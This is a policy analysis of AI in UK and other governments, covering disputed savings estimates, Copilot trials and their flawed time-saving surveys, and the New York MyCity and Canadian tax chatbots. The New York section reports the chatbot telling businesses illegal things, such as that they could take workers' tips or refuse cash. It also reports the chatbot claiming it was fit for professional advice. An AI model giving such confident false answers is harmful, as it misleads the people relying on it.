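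The framework also usefully tells analysts to test their assumptions, avoid counting a benefit twice, and compare waiting times and errors before and after automation. But it suggests using the exposure scores to decide which AI tools would have the biggest impact on a workforce. A department that starts with those scores will learn where AI could do the most work, which may not be where the public waits longest.

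### The Tony Blair Institute's £40 billion

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, estimated a similar total of about £40 billion a year. It also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to judge which public-sector tasks AI could automate. In *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government (Yet)*, Peixoto (2025) welcomed the attention the institute had brought to the subject but noted that it had shown potential without demonstrating that any real service could run this way. He had asked practitioners for compelling uses of generative AI in government and found the replies underwhelming, though he admits his search was not representative.

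The reliance on a chatbot to judge what chatbots can do matters less now than it did. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models can do far more, so its judgements may well have been too cautious. The bigger problem is that a list of tasks AI could do leaves out the cost of connecting it to a department's systems and what happens to the freed time. If AI takes over a quarter of a teacher's tasks, the class still needs a teacher. The school gains something, perhaps better lessons, but the £40 billion is a sum of salaries and the school still pays the teacher's salary.

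| Estimate | Yearly value | What it counts | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, January 2025 | Over £45 billion | Digitising the whole public sector, with or without AI | Earlier official analysis, scaled up |
| GDS, in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* | £6.3 billion | AI in the civil service, including £1.1 billion of cost reductions | Language model scored tasks in job descriptions |
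| GDS, in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* | £23.7 billion | AI and automation in health, education and the police | Assumed that automation takes over between a quarter and a third of tasks |
| Tony Blair Institute | About £40 billion | Public-sector tasks that AI could automate | GPT-4 judged the tasks |

DSIT has also estimated how much of each civil service grade's work is routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports the figures, which Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. DSIT estimated that executive officers spend 48 percent of their time on routine tasks, higher executive officers 23 percent, and senior executive officers, the next grade up, 43 percent. Senior civil servants apparently spend none. The method was not public, so outsiders could not check why the share halves between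 the first two of these grades and almost doubles at the third.

These estimates all cover the government's own use of AI. A senior official who spoke to Bowie under the name David Black worries about its use by people outside government. Many people never claim benefits they are entitled to, and public budgets depend on that. If a start-up offers to claim every entitlement for a small cut, the government could face more spending and casework than it planned for. Black argues that the government should offer such help first. No one knows whether he is right about the scale, but the cost would reduce the £45 billion.

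### Two committees and the government's reply

"Scan, pilot, scale" works only if the government learns from its pilots. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money in public spending, reported in *Use of AI in Government* that the government had no systematic way of collecting lessons from its pilots and few examples of AI working at scale. One department could therefore repeat a trial that had already failed in another.

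This weakness was already apparent in 2024, when officials and experts described a wide range of AI pilots at two round tables. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill concluded in *Whitehall and AI* that the government needed a consistent measure of success to decide which tools to extend and which to stop, and that nobody had settled who would decide. They thought the large number of pilots was a good sign and that politicians should tolerate failures. But failed pilots are worth their cost only if other departments hear about them.

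In a May 2026 letter to the committee, DSIT promised to carry out the recommendations in full but on revised timelines, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks Parliament. In July, DSIT's most senior official was still referring to a forthcoming plan when answering the committee's further questions about AI skills (Mian, 2026).

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026). The MPs found that the government had a vision of a "truly digital state" but no clear plan to reach it, and that its roadmap lacked overall measures of delivery. They listed four barriers: old systems, dependence on a few suppliers, reliance on overseas technology, and hype. Their example of hype was the "supposed" £45 billion.

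The committee was concerned about the effect of hype on officials as well as on the public. It argued that inflated projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and teach them that the government will reward over-optimism above achievement and honesty. This could plausibly explain how a policy of adopting AI before deciding its purpose can sustain itself. An official who reports that a pilot saved 20 minutes a day confirms a figure ministers have announced, whereas reporting no saving contradicts it. The committee gave no direct evidence that officials had skewed their reports in this way, but it did point to earlier programmes that had overspent or under-delivered, including the NHS's National Programme for IT and the identity service GOV.UK Verify.

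The government replied in October. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers said they could not publish annual figures for what each department and public body spends on digital transformation because their financial systems do not allow it, but they would consider improving this "over time". They agreed to write a strategy on dependence on suppliers, but did not take up the committee's call for a government chief digital officer of the highest civil service rank. By the time it replied, the government had abolished DSIT, the department that had run the programme.

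The admission about spending undermines the £45 billion estimate more than any criticism of the method, because the estimate counts gross benefits without subtracting the cost of achieving them. DSIT's review put the public sector's total technology spending at over £26 billion a year, but producing that figure took a special exercise. Hill told the committee that such exercises take so long that officials give up on repeating them. Without yearly figures, the government could announce in 2030 that digital services had saved billions, and nobody could check whether the services had cost more than that.

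### What civil servants say

The FDA, the union for senior civil servants, surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in 2025. Nearly two in three had used AI, Bowie reports, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration, such as organising meetings. Only 29 percent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work. One official could not tell which uses of AI the department had in mind, or "what outcomes it expects". Another said senior staff had first told them "Do not use", then explained the change of message poorly.

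A union's survey may attract people with complaints, and two comments cannot show how common the confusion is. Still, the first official was asking for what a use case would have supplied. Black describes the same problem from a more senior position. He says that ministers who have not thought it through tell departments to get on with AI, and that people below them are "scrabbling around" for something they can point to. He also thinks the best ideas come from junior staff, which is a reason to give them the tools early.

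The much larger Civil Service People Survey had similar results. About 26 percent of civil servants said AI was saving them more than an hour a week, while 71 percent expected it to change their job significantly within five years. Heloise Dunlop, who studies the civil service at the Institute for Government, asked what they thought was going to change. She is also still waiting for the government's workforce plan and argues that, without it, departments cannot know which skills to keep, build or automate.

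Dunlop also noticed that departments with the most front-line and operational staff have so far reported the smallest time savings from general chatbots. GDS's language model predicted that the potential benefits would be largest in those departments. Her explanation is that a work coach with back-to-back appointments in a job centre has little time for AI to save. The prediction may still come true if departments build tools for that work, such as the transcription tool that probation officers now use in meetings.

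### Why pilots stall on old systems

Even a pilot with a clear purpose can fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, described the pattern in a *Heywood Quarterly* article that Bowie quotes. A tool performs well in testing, but the department then discovers that its data sits in several systems, none of them authoritative, and that the steps of the work are buried in old code. To put one such tool into live use, the department would have had to change several interdependent systems. "No one could state with confidence what those changes would break", he wrote, or how long they would take or who owned the risk.

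In the benefits office's trial, for example, somebody exports 500 letters and the matching claims into a clean spreadsheet, and the AI drafts good replies. In live use, the tool must find the claimant's address in one system and the payment record in another, and the two may identify the claimant differently. It must then record its reply in a third system, written decades ago by people who have since retired. The trial showed that the model could write the letter, but not that the tool could work across these systems, which is harder.

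DSIT estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were outdated in 2024, up from 26 percent a year earlier, and in some police forces and NHS trusts the share was 60 to 70 percent. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill mention a pensions payment system from 1988 and a police database from 1974. Pension Credit has an online application form, but caseworkers have to retype the answers into several older systems. Only 27 percent of the leaders who answered DSIT's survey thought their organisation's data gave a complete view of its operations.

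Ruth Kelly, chief analyst at the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, says that fixing old systems matters more than building AI on top of them. The government has started with AI instead. Its AI Taskforce began in July 2026, but for old systems it has promised only an action plan, due by the end of 2026, for setting up a taskforce. DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that it could not rank old systems across government from its 2024 data, which were incomplete and out of date, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). How outdated a system was also turned out to be a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused.

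The state of these systems also complicates the case for starting from need. Jack Perschke, founder of the company Great Wave AI, told Bowie that departments have it "completely the wrong way round" when they go use case by use case, because each use then needs its own expensive build and the budget runs out after the first. He would first build shared infrastructure for connecting AI tools, checking their output and logging what they do, then add uses cheaply. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but the economics are sound. Cleaning up a department's data may cost more than any single use would justify, though twenty uses together might justify it. A government that starts from need would therefore have to appraise the shared work against a list of likely uses, as it would a road.

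Bowie suggests that the hope of better AI is the best argument yet for finally paying for the repairs. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill thought AI was just as likely to become a stopgap that lets departments put them off. A chatbot that reads badly organised files reasonably well makes reorganising them less urgent.

### Acceleration without direction

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank that is enthusiastic about AI, makes a broader criticism. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) accept that AI will be transformative and credit the UK with being ahead of many countries, for example in having its own AI engineers inside government. But they argue that ministers have treated the growth of the AI sector as an end in itself. The government's headline measures of success are investment and sector growth, while uses with public value appear as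 case studies. Many of these are small, such as help with planning decisions or a tool that converts text to British spelling.

An IPPR analysis of 3,200 organisations that sell AI as part of what they offer found that 85 percent of applications were for general process improvements and only 15 percent were for a specific problem in a specific sector. Health companies mostly work on treatment and diagnosis, while the practitioners IPPR studied wanted help with prevention and community care. Powell and Jung want sector experts to help choose the priorities, because governments that only speed up adoption will get more of what companies already make.

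Powell and Jung published in April 2026, three months before Burnham's taskforce, and some of what they wanted has happened since. AI now has a minister at Cabinet and a unit with a remit for public services. But that remit also covers growth, and Powell and Jung wanted ministers to stop confusing the two aims. A contract that helps a British AI company expand could count as a success for the taskforce even if patients noticed no difference.

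IPPR proposes placing AI engineers in schools, hospitals and councils to find out what would help before the government makes large commitments. The Ministry of Justice has tried this. It is a better way to find uses than emailing everyone to encourage experiments, because the engineer sees the work, but it still starts with the technology. Powell and Jung say that a lack of community services is a central obstacle in public health, and that adding AI to a system that fails disadvantaged people would widen the gap. An engineer sent to a hospital to find uses for AI might conclude that it needs more community nurses, and the scheme would have to let the engineer report that.

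## The Microsoft Copilot trials and what time savings prove

The £45 billion was an estimate of what AI and digital services might save. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, governments also have reports from people who used it. Copilot is a paid assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. A user types a request, and a large language model drafts the email, summarises the meeting or searches the files the user has permission to open. British and Australian officials both ran large trials of it in 2024.

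The Australian and British governments both chose Copilot before deciding what problem it should solve. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), the Australian government wanted staff to experiment with generative AI, and chose Copilot because it was quick to deploy, worked within applications staff already knew, and was covered by existing contracts with Microsoft. Those are sensible reasons for an experiment, but none concerns a task that the public service needed to do better. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) aimed to find out what value such an assistant would bring across a large part of government. GDS defined value as gains in efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction, and named no result that would have led it to advise against the tool.

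### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government. Each organisation took at least 1,000 licences. GDS did not explain how the organisations chose individual users, and the trial had no comparison group.

Towards the end of the trial, GDS surveyed the users, and 7,115 replied. It asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, in bands running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results to get 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Seventeen percent noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

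Users had no way to report that they lost time by using Copilot. Someone who spent ten extra minutes a day correcting its work would have had to tick the lowest band, which the midpoint method counts as a small saving. The 60-minute cap, however, understated large savings, because a user who saved two hours was counted as saving one.

A bigger problem is that the survey over-represents people who used the tool. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used Copilot at all, but in Microsoft's usage records about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes per licence. The true figure is probably between 9 and 26, since many non-respondents were using Copilot too.

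Copilot saved the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes, followed by making presentations, at 19. It saved about 9 minutes on scheduling meetings and similar chores, but these came up more often. Policy staff benefited less, partly because Copilot handled nuance and contradictory sources poorly. Even so, 82 percent of respondents did not want to go back to working without it.

GDS acknowledged that the figure relied on users' own estimates of their savings, and that it could not identify how they spent the time saved. Ministers were less careful in a written statement of 2 June 2025, crediting the experiment with a "robust methodology" and "eye-opening findings" (UK Parliament, 2025). The method could establish that thousands of civil servants liked Copilot and believed it helped them, but not how much time they actually saved.

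### Diaries and a stopwatch

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, ran its own, more thorough study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, so that the evidence would not come only from enthusiasts.

Licence holders then kept a diary for a week, mostly in mid-November 2024. For each task they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, and whether they used what Copilot produced. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 percent. Only 18 percent of those came from the randomly chosen staff, so most still came from volunteers.

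The evaluators made two corrections that GDS did not. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away Copilot's output, or had only attempted the task because Copilot was there. With these corrections, generating images went from appearing to save an hour and a half per task to losing half an hour. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4.

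After both corrections, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document, 0.8 on summarising research, 0.7 each on transcribing a meeting and searching for information, and 0.2 on writing an email. It saved no time on presentations, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer, although the scheduling figure comes from only 14 diary entries.

These figures count hours saved per task, so they can't be compared directly with GDS's 26 minutes a day. Multiplying each corrected saving by the number of times diarists recorded the task gives about 600 hours, or two hours per diarist for the week, which is roughly 24 minutes a day. This conversion is crude, and the department warned that its findings were not comparable with those of other departments, but it and GDS seem to have found similar time savings.

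The department also had a researcher watch and time eleven staff, some with Copilot and some without, as they did set tasks. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
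| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users finished the summary in less than a third of the time and did it better. They finished the slide sooner but with many more mistakes, and they were slower and less accurate in Excel. Each comparison had only two or three people on each side, so one skilled spreadsheet user could have produced the Excel result. The department therefore treated the sessions as supplementary, but still concluded that they showed similar trends to the diaries and so that self-reporting had biased the results little. That seems generous, because diarists had reported saving time on data analysis but not on presentations.

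The evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This does not show that Copilot failed, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, the department collected little data on it, and it asked only six of these colleagues.

### Users against non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions published a third British result, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, in January 2026. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and covered 3,549 central office staff. They got their licences first come, first served, often because a manager or colleague had put them forward. Job centre staff got none, so the trial could not test Heloise Dunlop's point that people with back-to-back appointments have little time for AI to save.

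Unlike GDS, the department had a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users of similar grade and business area about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. After adjusting for differences such as age, job and interest in AI, it published an estimate that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Without the adjustment for interest in AI, the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes.

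The evaluators made the adjustment because users were much keener on AI than non-users, and they thought keen people may spend longer on tasks such as polishing emails whether or not they have Copilot. Ignoring this would have understated the saving. But they had measured nobody before the trial, so they asked users in February how interested they had been at the start. Users who had come to like Copilot may well have wrongly remembered being keen all along. If enough of them did, the adjustment made the result less accurate. The safest reading is therefore a range from 10 to 19.

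The department presented its headline figure of 19 minutes as a user's saving for the day, but it looks like a typical saving on one task. The evaluation also gives daily savings for eight separate tasks, including 26 minutes for searching for information, 25 for writing emails and 9 for meeting notes. These average 19 minutes and add up to 155. If the headline figure is an average per task, a user who did all eight would save more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. Either way, the 19 minutes and GDS's 26 are not directly comparable.

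### Australia's two answers

The Australian trial ran earlier, from January to June 2024, and used an older version of Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency counted about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies, while Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial* reported more than 7,600 staff and a cost of over A$1.2 million. Participants nominated themselves, and there was no comparison group.

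Users estimated that they saved around an hour a day on summarising, preparing first drafts and searching for information. That cannot be an average for all users, since only a third used Copilot daily. Sixty-nine percent agreed that it made them faster, and 61 percent that it improved the quality of their work. For some activities, up to 7 percent said it added time, and the agency found that checking and editing cancelled part of the gain. Vivek Puthucode, a Microsoft executive, described the same evaluation as evidence of "significant productivity gains" (Puthucode, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*).

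About 65 percent of managers also saw their teams become more productive. But in another survey during the trial, 61 percent of managers could not confidently tell which work Copilot had helped produce. They may have noticed a general improvement, but they would have had trouble identifying its cause.

The agency then recommended that departments study their workflows to find more use cases "that could improve generative AI adoption". This made use cases a means of increasing adoption, when they should be the reason for it.

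The Australian Treasury joined late because of the national budget and ran its own evaluation. *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 volunteers over 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August 2024. The Treasury wrote down four use cases before the trial began, such as producing meeting minutes and drafting project plans. It also surveyed people before and after the trial, which GDS and the two British departments did not do.

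Before the trial, 85 percent expected Copilot to speed up their tasks, and afterwards 49 percent agreed that it had. Among people who answered both surveys, the share who felt negative about using it rose from zero to 21 percent. Fifty-nine percent said it had helped with no more than a quarter of their weekly work. People who had given up on Copilot were probably less likely to fill in the final survey, so these results may be too positive.

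Forty-nine managers also replied. Eighty percent had seen no effect on how promptly their staff finished work, 65 percent had seen none on its quality, and 59 percent had seen none on efficiency. Some individual stories were still impressive. One official usually took six or seven hours to compare three suppliers' quotes against the official criteria, and did it with Copilot in under an hour, including checking. The evaluators advised that any future rollout should give licences first to staff who can show a likely benefit.

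### Why the headline findings differ

| Trial | How users joined | Comparison group | Headline on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | Volunteers | None | About an hour a day on three kinds of task, as users estimated it |
| Australian Treasury | Volunteers | None | 49% said tasks went faster; nobody measured minutes |
| Government Digital Service | Not stated | None | 26 minutes a day, as users estimated it |
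| Department for Business and Trade | About 70% volunteers, 30% random | Only for six interviewees and the observed tasks | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost per task |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Volunteers and nominees | 2,535 non-users, not random | 19 minutes a day |

Much of the disagreement between the trials' results comes from differences in the questions staff were asked. The same person could save an hour on days when they have a report to summarise, 1.3 hours on a long draft, and 26 minutes on an average day. The trials are also not independent, since staff from both British departments took part in the cross-government experiment.

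Estimates of time saved also depend on who is judging. A user sees a draft appear in seconds, but a manager sees the briefing a week later, after several people have revised it. The Australian Treasury gave this as one reason why savings were harder to find on finished work than on meeting notes. Security settings also left the Treasury's Copilot with little or no access to the web, and staff compared it unfavourably with the chatbots they used at home.

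In the much larger Civil Service People Survey, only 26 percent reported saving more than an hour a week. An hour a week is 12 minutes a day, less than half the average saving that GDS's respondents claimed. The survey includes many people without a Copilot licence, so it understates what the tool might do for them. But a minister planning a universal rollout should not assume that the other three quarters will save as much as the volunteers did.

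All the trials tested software from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, and a test of Excel analysis today might well give the opposite result. But asking volunteers to estimate their own time savings still has the same weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that tries to do better. It measures how much AI helps with common workplace tasks and aims for a representative sample of British workers.

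### From a minute saved to a realised benefit

Economists define productivity as output relative to the inputs used to produce it. Parker (2026) points out in *Measuring up* that a company can add up its sales, whereas a public service has to decide what counts as output. British statisticians, for example, count knee operations but also measure how patients fare afterwards. A minute saved on an email reduces an input, but it makes the service more productive only if the output holds up and somebody uses the minute well.

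The first is checking. In the Department for Business and Trade diaries, 30 percent of presentations and 29 percent of code reviews took longer to check than usual, while about half of emails took less time. Less checking could mean that Copilot writes cleaner emails or that people read them less carefully, and the diaries can't show which. Some interviewees admitted that they might not review output thoroughly if nobody else would see it. One user in the Department for Work and Pensions had to check so much material for relevance that doing the job by hand from the start would have been better.

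Saved time also has to come in periods long enough to use. Twenty-six minutes a day may be split into short gaps, such as five minutes before one meeting and three after another. Of the Work and Pensions users who saved time, 89 percent said they put it into other work, but nobody knows how much of it they used that way. Staff at Business and Trade mentioned strategic thinking, training and a lunchtime walk. The walk may benefit staff, but it would be hard to count in a business case.

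Managers then decide how to use the time saved. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied social workers who use AI to transcribe their conversations. The social workers hoped to spend the time with the people they support, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Parker accepts that higher caseloads could still be a productivity gain, but productivity could fall if they drove social workers out of the profession or left less time for safe practice.

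Quality can drop without the user noticing. If someone using Copilot makes a slide in 11 minutes instead of 18, but a colleague then spends 15 minutes correcting its errors, the user still reports a saving and the colleague's time goes unrecorded. Twenty-two percent of the Business and Trade diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact.

Finally, the work has to be needed. The corrections at Business and Trade cut the apparent saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, partly because they accounted for tasks people would otherwise have skipped. Some of those tasks were presumably worth doing, but more brainstorming doesn't help a department that wants shorter queues.

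Some benefits to staff don't depend on this chain. A Business and Trade official with a hearing disability could stop concentrating so hard in meetings, because Copilot would supply anything they missed. Neurodiverse staff there were more likely than others to recommend the tool, and users with dyslexia, dyspraxia and ADHD gave similar accounts in the other trials. These accounts are some of the best evidence in the trials. They point to a specific need that a department could meet without buying everyone a licence.

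### What a licence has to save

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the later links in the chain:

**Annual value per licence = hours saved a year × hourly staff cost × share of the saved time put to use − licence − training − checking**

GDS's saving of 26 minutes a day comes to about 95 hours over 220 working days. The rest of this calculation assumes that an hour of staff time costs £30, including pension and national insurance contributions, and that a licence costs £300 a year, although the real price depends on the department's deal with Microsoft. It also assumes five hours of training, worth £150, and five minutes of checking a day, worth £550 a year. The costs total £1,000 a year.

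At £30 an hour, about 95 hours are worth £2,860. If staff put all the saved time to good use, the department gains £1,860 per licence. If they use half, it gains £430, and if they use a quarter, it loses £285. It breaks even at 35 percent.

| Minutes saved a day | Hours a year | Net value if staff use all of the time | Half | A quarter | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (GDS's average) | 95 | £1,860 | £430 | −£285 | 35% |
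| 19 (the Work and Pensions headline) | 70 | £1,090 | £45 | −£480 | 48% |
| 12 (an hour a week) | 44 | £320 | −£340 | −£670 | 76% |

On these assumptions, each minute saved per day is worth £110 a year. To cover its cost, a licence therefore has to save about 9 minutes a day if staff use all of the time, 18 if they use half and 36 if they use a quarter. If the people who didn't answer the survey saved nothing, GDS's average would be 9 minutes per licence, which would only just cover the cost even if staff used all of the time.

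If users had already allowed for checking when they estimated their time savings, the cost of checking should not be counted again. The costs then fall to £450, and at 26 minutes a day the department breaks even when staff use 16 percent of the time saved. In that case, buying looks well justified.

The Australian Treasury similarly calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of the licence. The British assumptions give 14 minutes a week if the licence is the only cost. The Treasury left out training and checking, and did not measure whether its staff had moved the 13 minutes. It judged from their own accounts that most of them probably had.

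Across 20,000 licences, Copilot would produce a gain of £8.6 million a year if staff used half the time they saved, but a loss of £5.7 million if they used a quarter. None of the trials measured how much of the saved time staff used.

Even a positive total only estimates what staff time is worth, and the department may never spend less as a result. Ninety-five hours is about 6 percent of a working year, so 17 people would together save roughly the time of one full-time colleague. The department would save money only if it left a post empty and redistributed the work. If it wanted a better service instead, it would have to give the 17 people more cases or have them finish existing ones sooner, and then check that they did.

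### "Measuring up" and the case for cheap measures

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing on such studies, also called *Measuring up*, by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies. They found that evidence about AI in the public sector was mixed and that positive figures got the headlines. Their colleague Parker singles out surveys that ask people to estimate their savings without offering an option for tasks that took longer. GDS's question did this. She adds that people are well known to be poor at reporting how they use their time.

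Few of the studies follow a tool after its pilot ends, and many estimates omit its lifetime cost or what else the money could have bought. AI companies also shape much of the research and how people present it. Deshmukh and Davies warned that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). They were particularly worried about tools that automate the civil service's current ways of estimating productivity, because such tools spread the flaws of one study to many business cases. GDS's scoring of job descriptions seems to be an example.

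They propose publishing ranges instead of single figures, tracking errors and service quality alongside time, checking people's estimates against observed work, and accepting that a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The Department for Business and Trade had already done much of this. It published the tasks that got slower, and through its observed sessions, though small, it found an Excel problem that the diaries had missed.

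There is a reasonable defence of GDS. Copilot drafts emails and summarises meetings, and a person decides what to do with the result. A licence costs little compared with a salary, so it may need to save only a few minutes a day to pay for itself. A careful randomised study might take a year, and the supplier would have replaced the software by then. Few departments ask for proof of better public services before buying a word processor. For a tool this cheap and easy to cancel, a survey of users may be enough evidence for a manager to renew it for another year.

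This defence works for a few thousand licences. It gets weaker as the purchase grows, because training, checking and dependence on the supplier also grow. It is weaker still when ministers use a survey average as evidence of savings across the whole state. It also fails when staff use the assistant for riskier work, such as scoring suppliers' bids, where a company could lose a contract because of a mistake.

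Better evidence need not cost much more. Business and Trade got a far more useful estimate by also asking in its diary whether people used the output and whether they would have done the task anyway. The Australian Treasury used a short survey to measure expectations before its trial. Work and Pensions gave out licences first come, first served, and then needed elaborate statistics to compensate. If more people wanted a licence than could have one, it could have drawn names at random and used those who missed out as the comparison group.

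## Public chatbots in New York City and at the Canada Revenue Agency

A civil servant can correct a bad draft from Copilot before anyone else sees it, but a chatbot on a government website answers members of the public directly, and they are asking because they don't know the answer. New York City and the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects Canada's taxes, both put such a chatbot online. Their purpose was clearer than the Pentagon's for GenAI.mil, since officials could say who would use the chatbots and for what. But neither government seems to have told the public how often its chatbot's answers had to be right.

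### A guide for business owners

Mayor Eric Adams launched New York's chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website that was supposed to bring the city's services together. Small business owners had told Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, that navigating the city government was one of their two biggest problems, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch. A 2022 city law had already called for a single portal for them. Adams said many people dreaded phoning an agency with a basic question.

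Mayor Adams also wanted to show what AI could do for city government, and he presented the chatbot as an example when he released the city's AI Action Plan that day. The plan promised a framework to help agencies weigh the risks of an AI tool and decide whether it was the right technology, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). The city therefore launched its first citywide AI chatbot before it had written that framework.

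The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. Adams was too optimistic when he said that confining it to these pages would ensure "accurate and correct information". Chatbots of this kind usually search a set of pages for passages that resemble the question, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Confining the search keeps out rumours from the wider internet, but the search can still miss the relevant page, and the model can still misread a page or fill a gap with a plausible guess. If someone asks whether a shop may refuse cash and the search returns only a page about card payments, the model may well wrongly answer yes.

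At the launch, Kim asked the chatbot how to start a restaurant, and it listed the steps. One business owner said she had taken part in usability testing, which checks whether people can find their way around a site. Officials did not mention testing the chatbot on questions with known answers to see how often it was wrong. THE CITY (2024), a local news outlet, obtained a recording in which Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the tool, later recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

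### Illegal advice

Reporters from THE CITY and The Markup, an outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot in March 2024, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026). The chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

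After the story appeared, the Associated Press got equally bad answers from the chatbot (Offenhartz, 2024). According to those answers, an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled if staff assessed the damage and told customers.

The reporters were looking for mistakes and published no error rate, but the mistakes they found concerned tips, cash and wages, which are among the first things a new employer has to get right. When THE CITY repeated word for word a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, the replies also differed sharply from the one he had received. Anyone testing such a chatbot therefore has to ask each question several times.

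Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" and kept the chatbot online. He said that letting users find the problems was how technology got built, and that only fearful people would run away from it. The city made its warning more prominent, telling users to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot then answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

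Adams's position has some merit, since the city had labelled the chatbot a trial version and software teams do fix many faults after release. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to early online maps, which also sent people the wrong way. But a driver notices a wrong turn within minutes, whereas a restaurant owner who has been keeping part of the tips may learn of the mistake from a lawsuit a year later. The warning also removed much of the benefit, because an owner who double-checks every answer still has to read the city's web pages, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

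Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Offenhartz that the affair should make cities think about "what problem they are trying to solve". New York knew what problem it was trying to solve but did not go on to decide what would count as solving it.

### How the chatbot ended

The city improved some answers and, according to The Markup, appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general. At the end of that year the chatbot was still officially in testing. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, concluded in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) that the chatbot could not give accurate or consistent information.

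The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), a summary of the same audit, lists seven recommendations. One was to run "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers look for questions that produce bad answers. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran MyCity, disagreed with all seven. The comptroller could publish criticism but had no power to shut down any part of MyCity. Most of the office's objections concerned project management. It argued that the auditors had assumed the wrong method of software development and misunderstood what the portal was for.

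A member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting on New York City's chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. In January 2026, the month he became mayor, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first stories about it.

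The chatbot's full cost is not publicly known. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but the running costs are unclear. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, told the City Council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not public. When asked at the launch how much the city had spent so far, its chief technology officer promised to follow up. The $100 million that appears in some accounts is the cost of the whole MyCity portal, of which the chatbot was a small part.

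### Charlie, a chatbot with scripts

The Canada Revenue Agency introduced its chatbot, Charlie, in February 2020 to help people with general questions about filing their taxes. Unlike the New York chatbot, Charlie was a rule-based system that matched questions to answers staff had already written. Such a system can't invent a rule, as New York's chatbot did about rat-bitten cheese, but it is useless or misleading when staff haven't written the right answer. Los Angeles took a similar approach with its city chatbots, using curated content and no language model.

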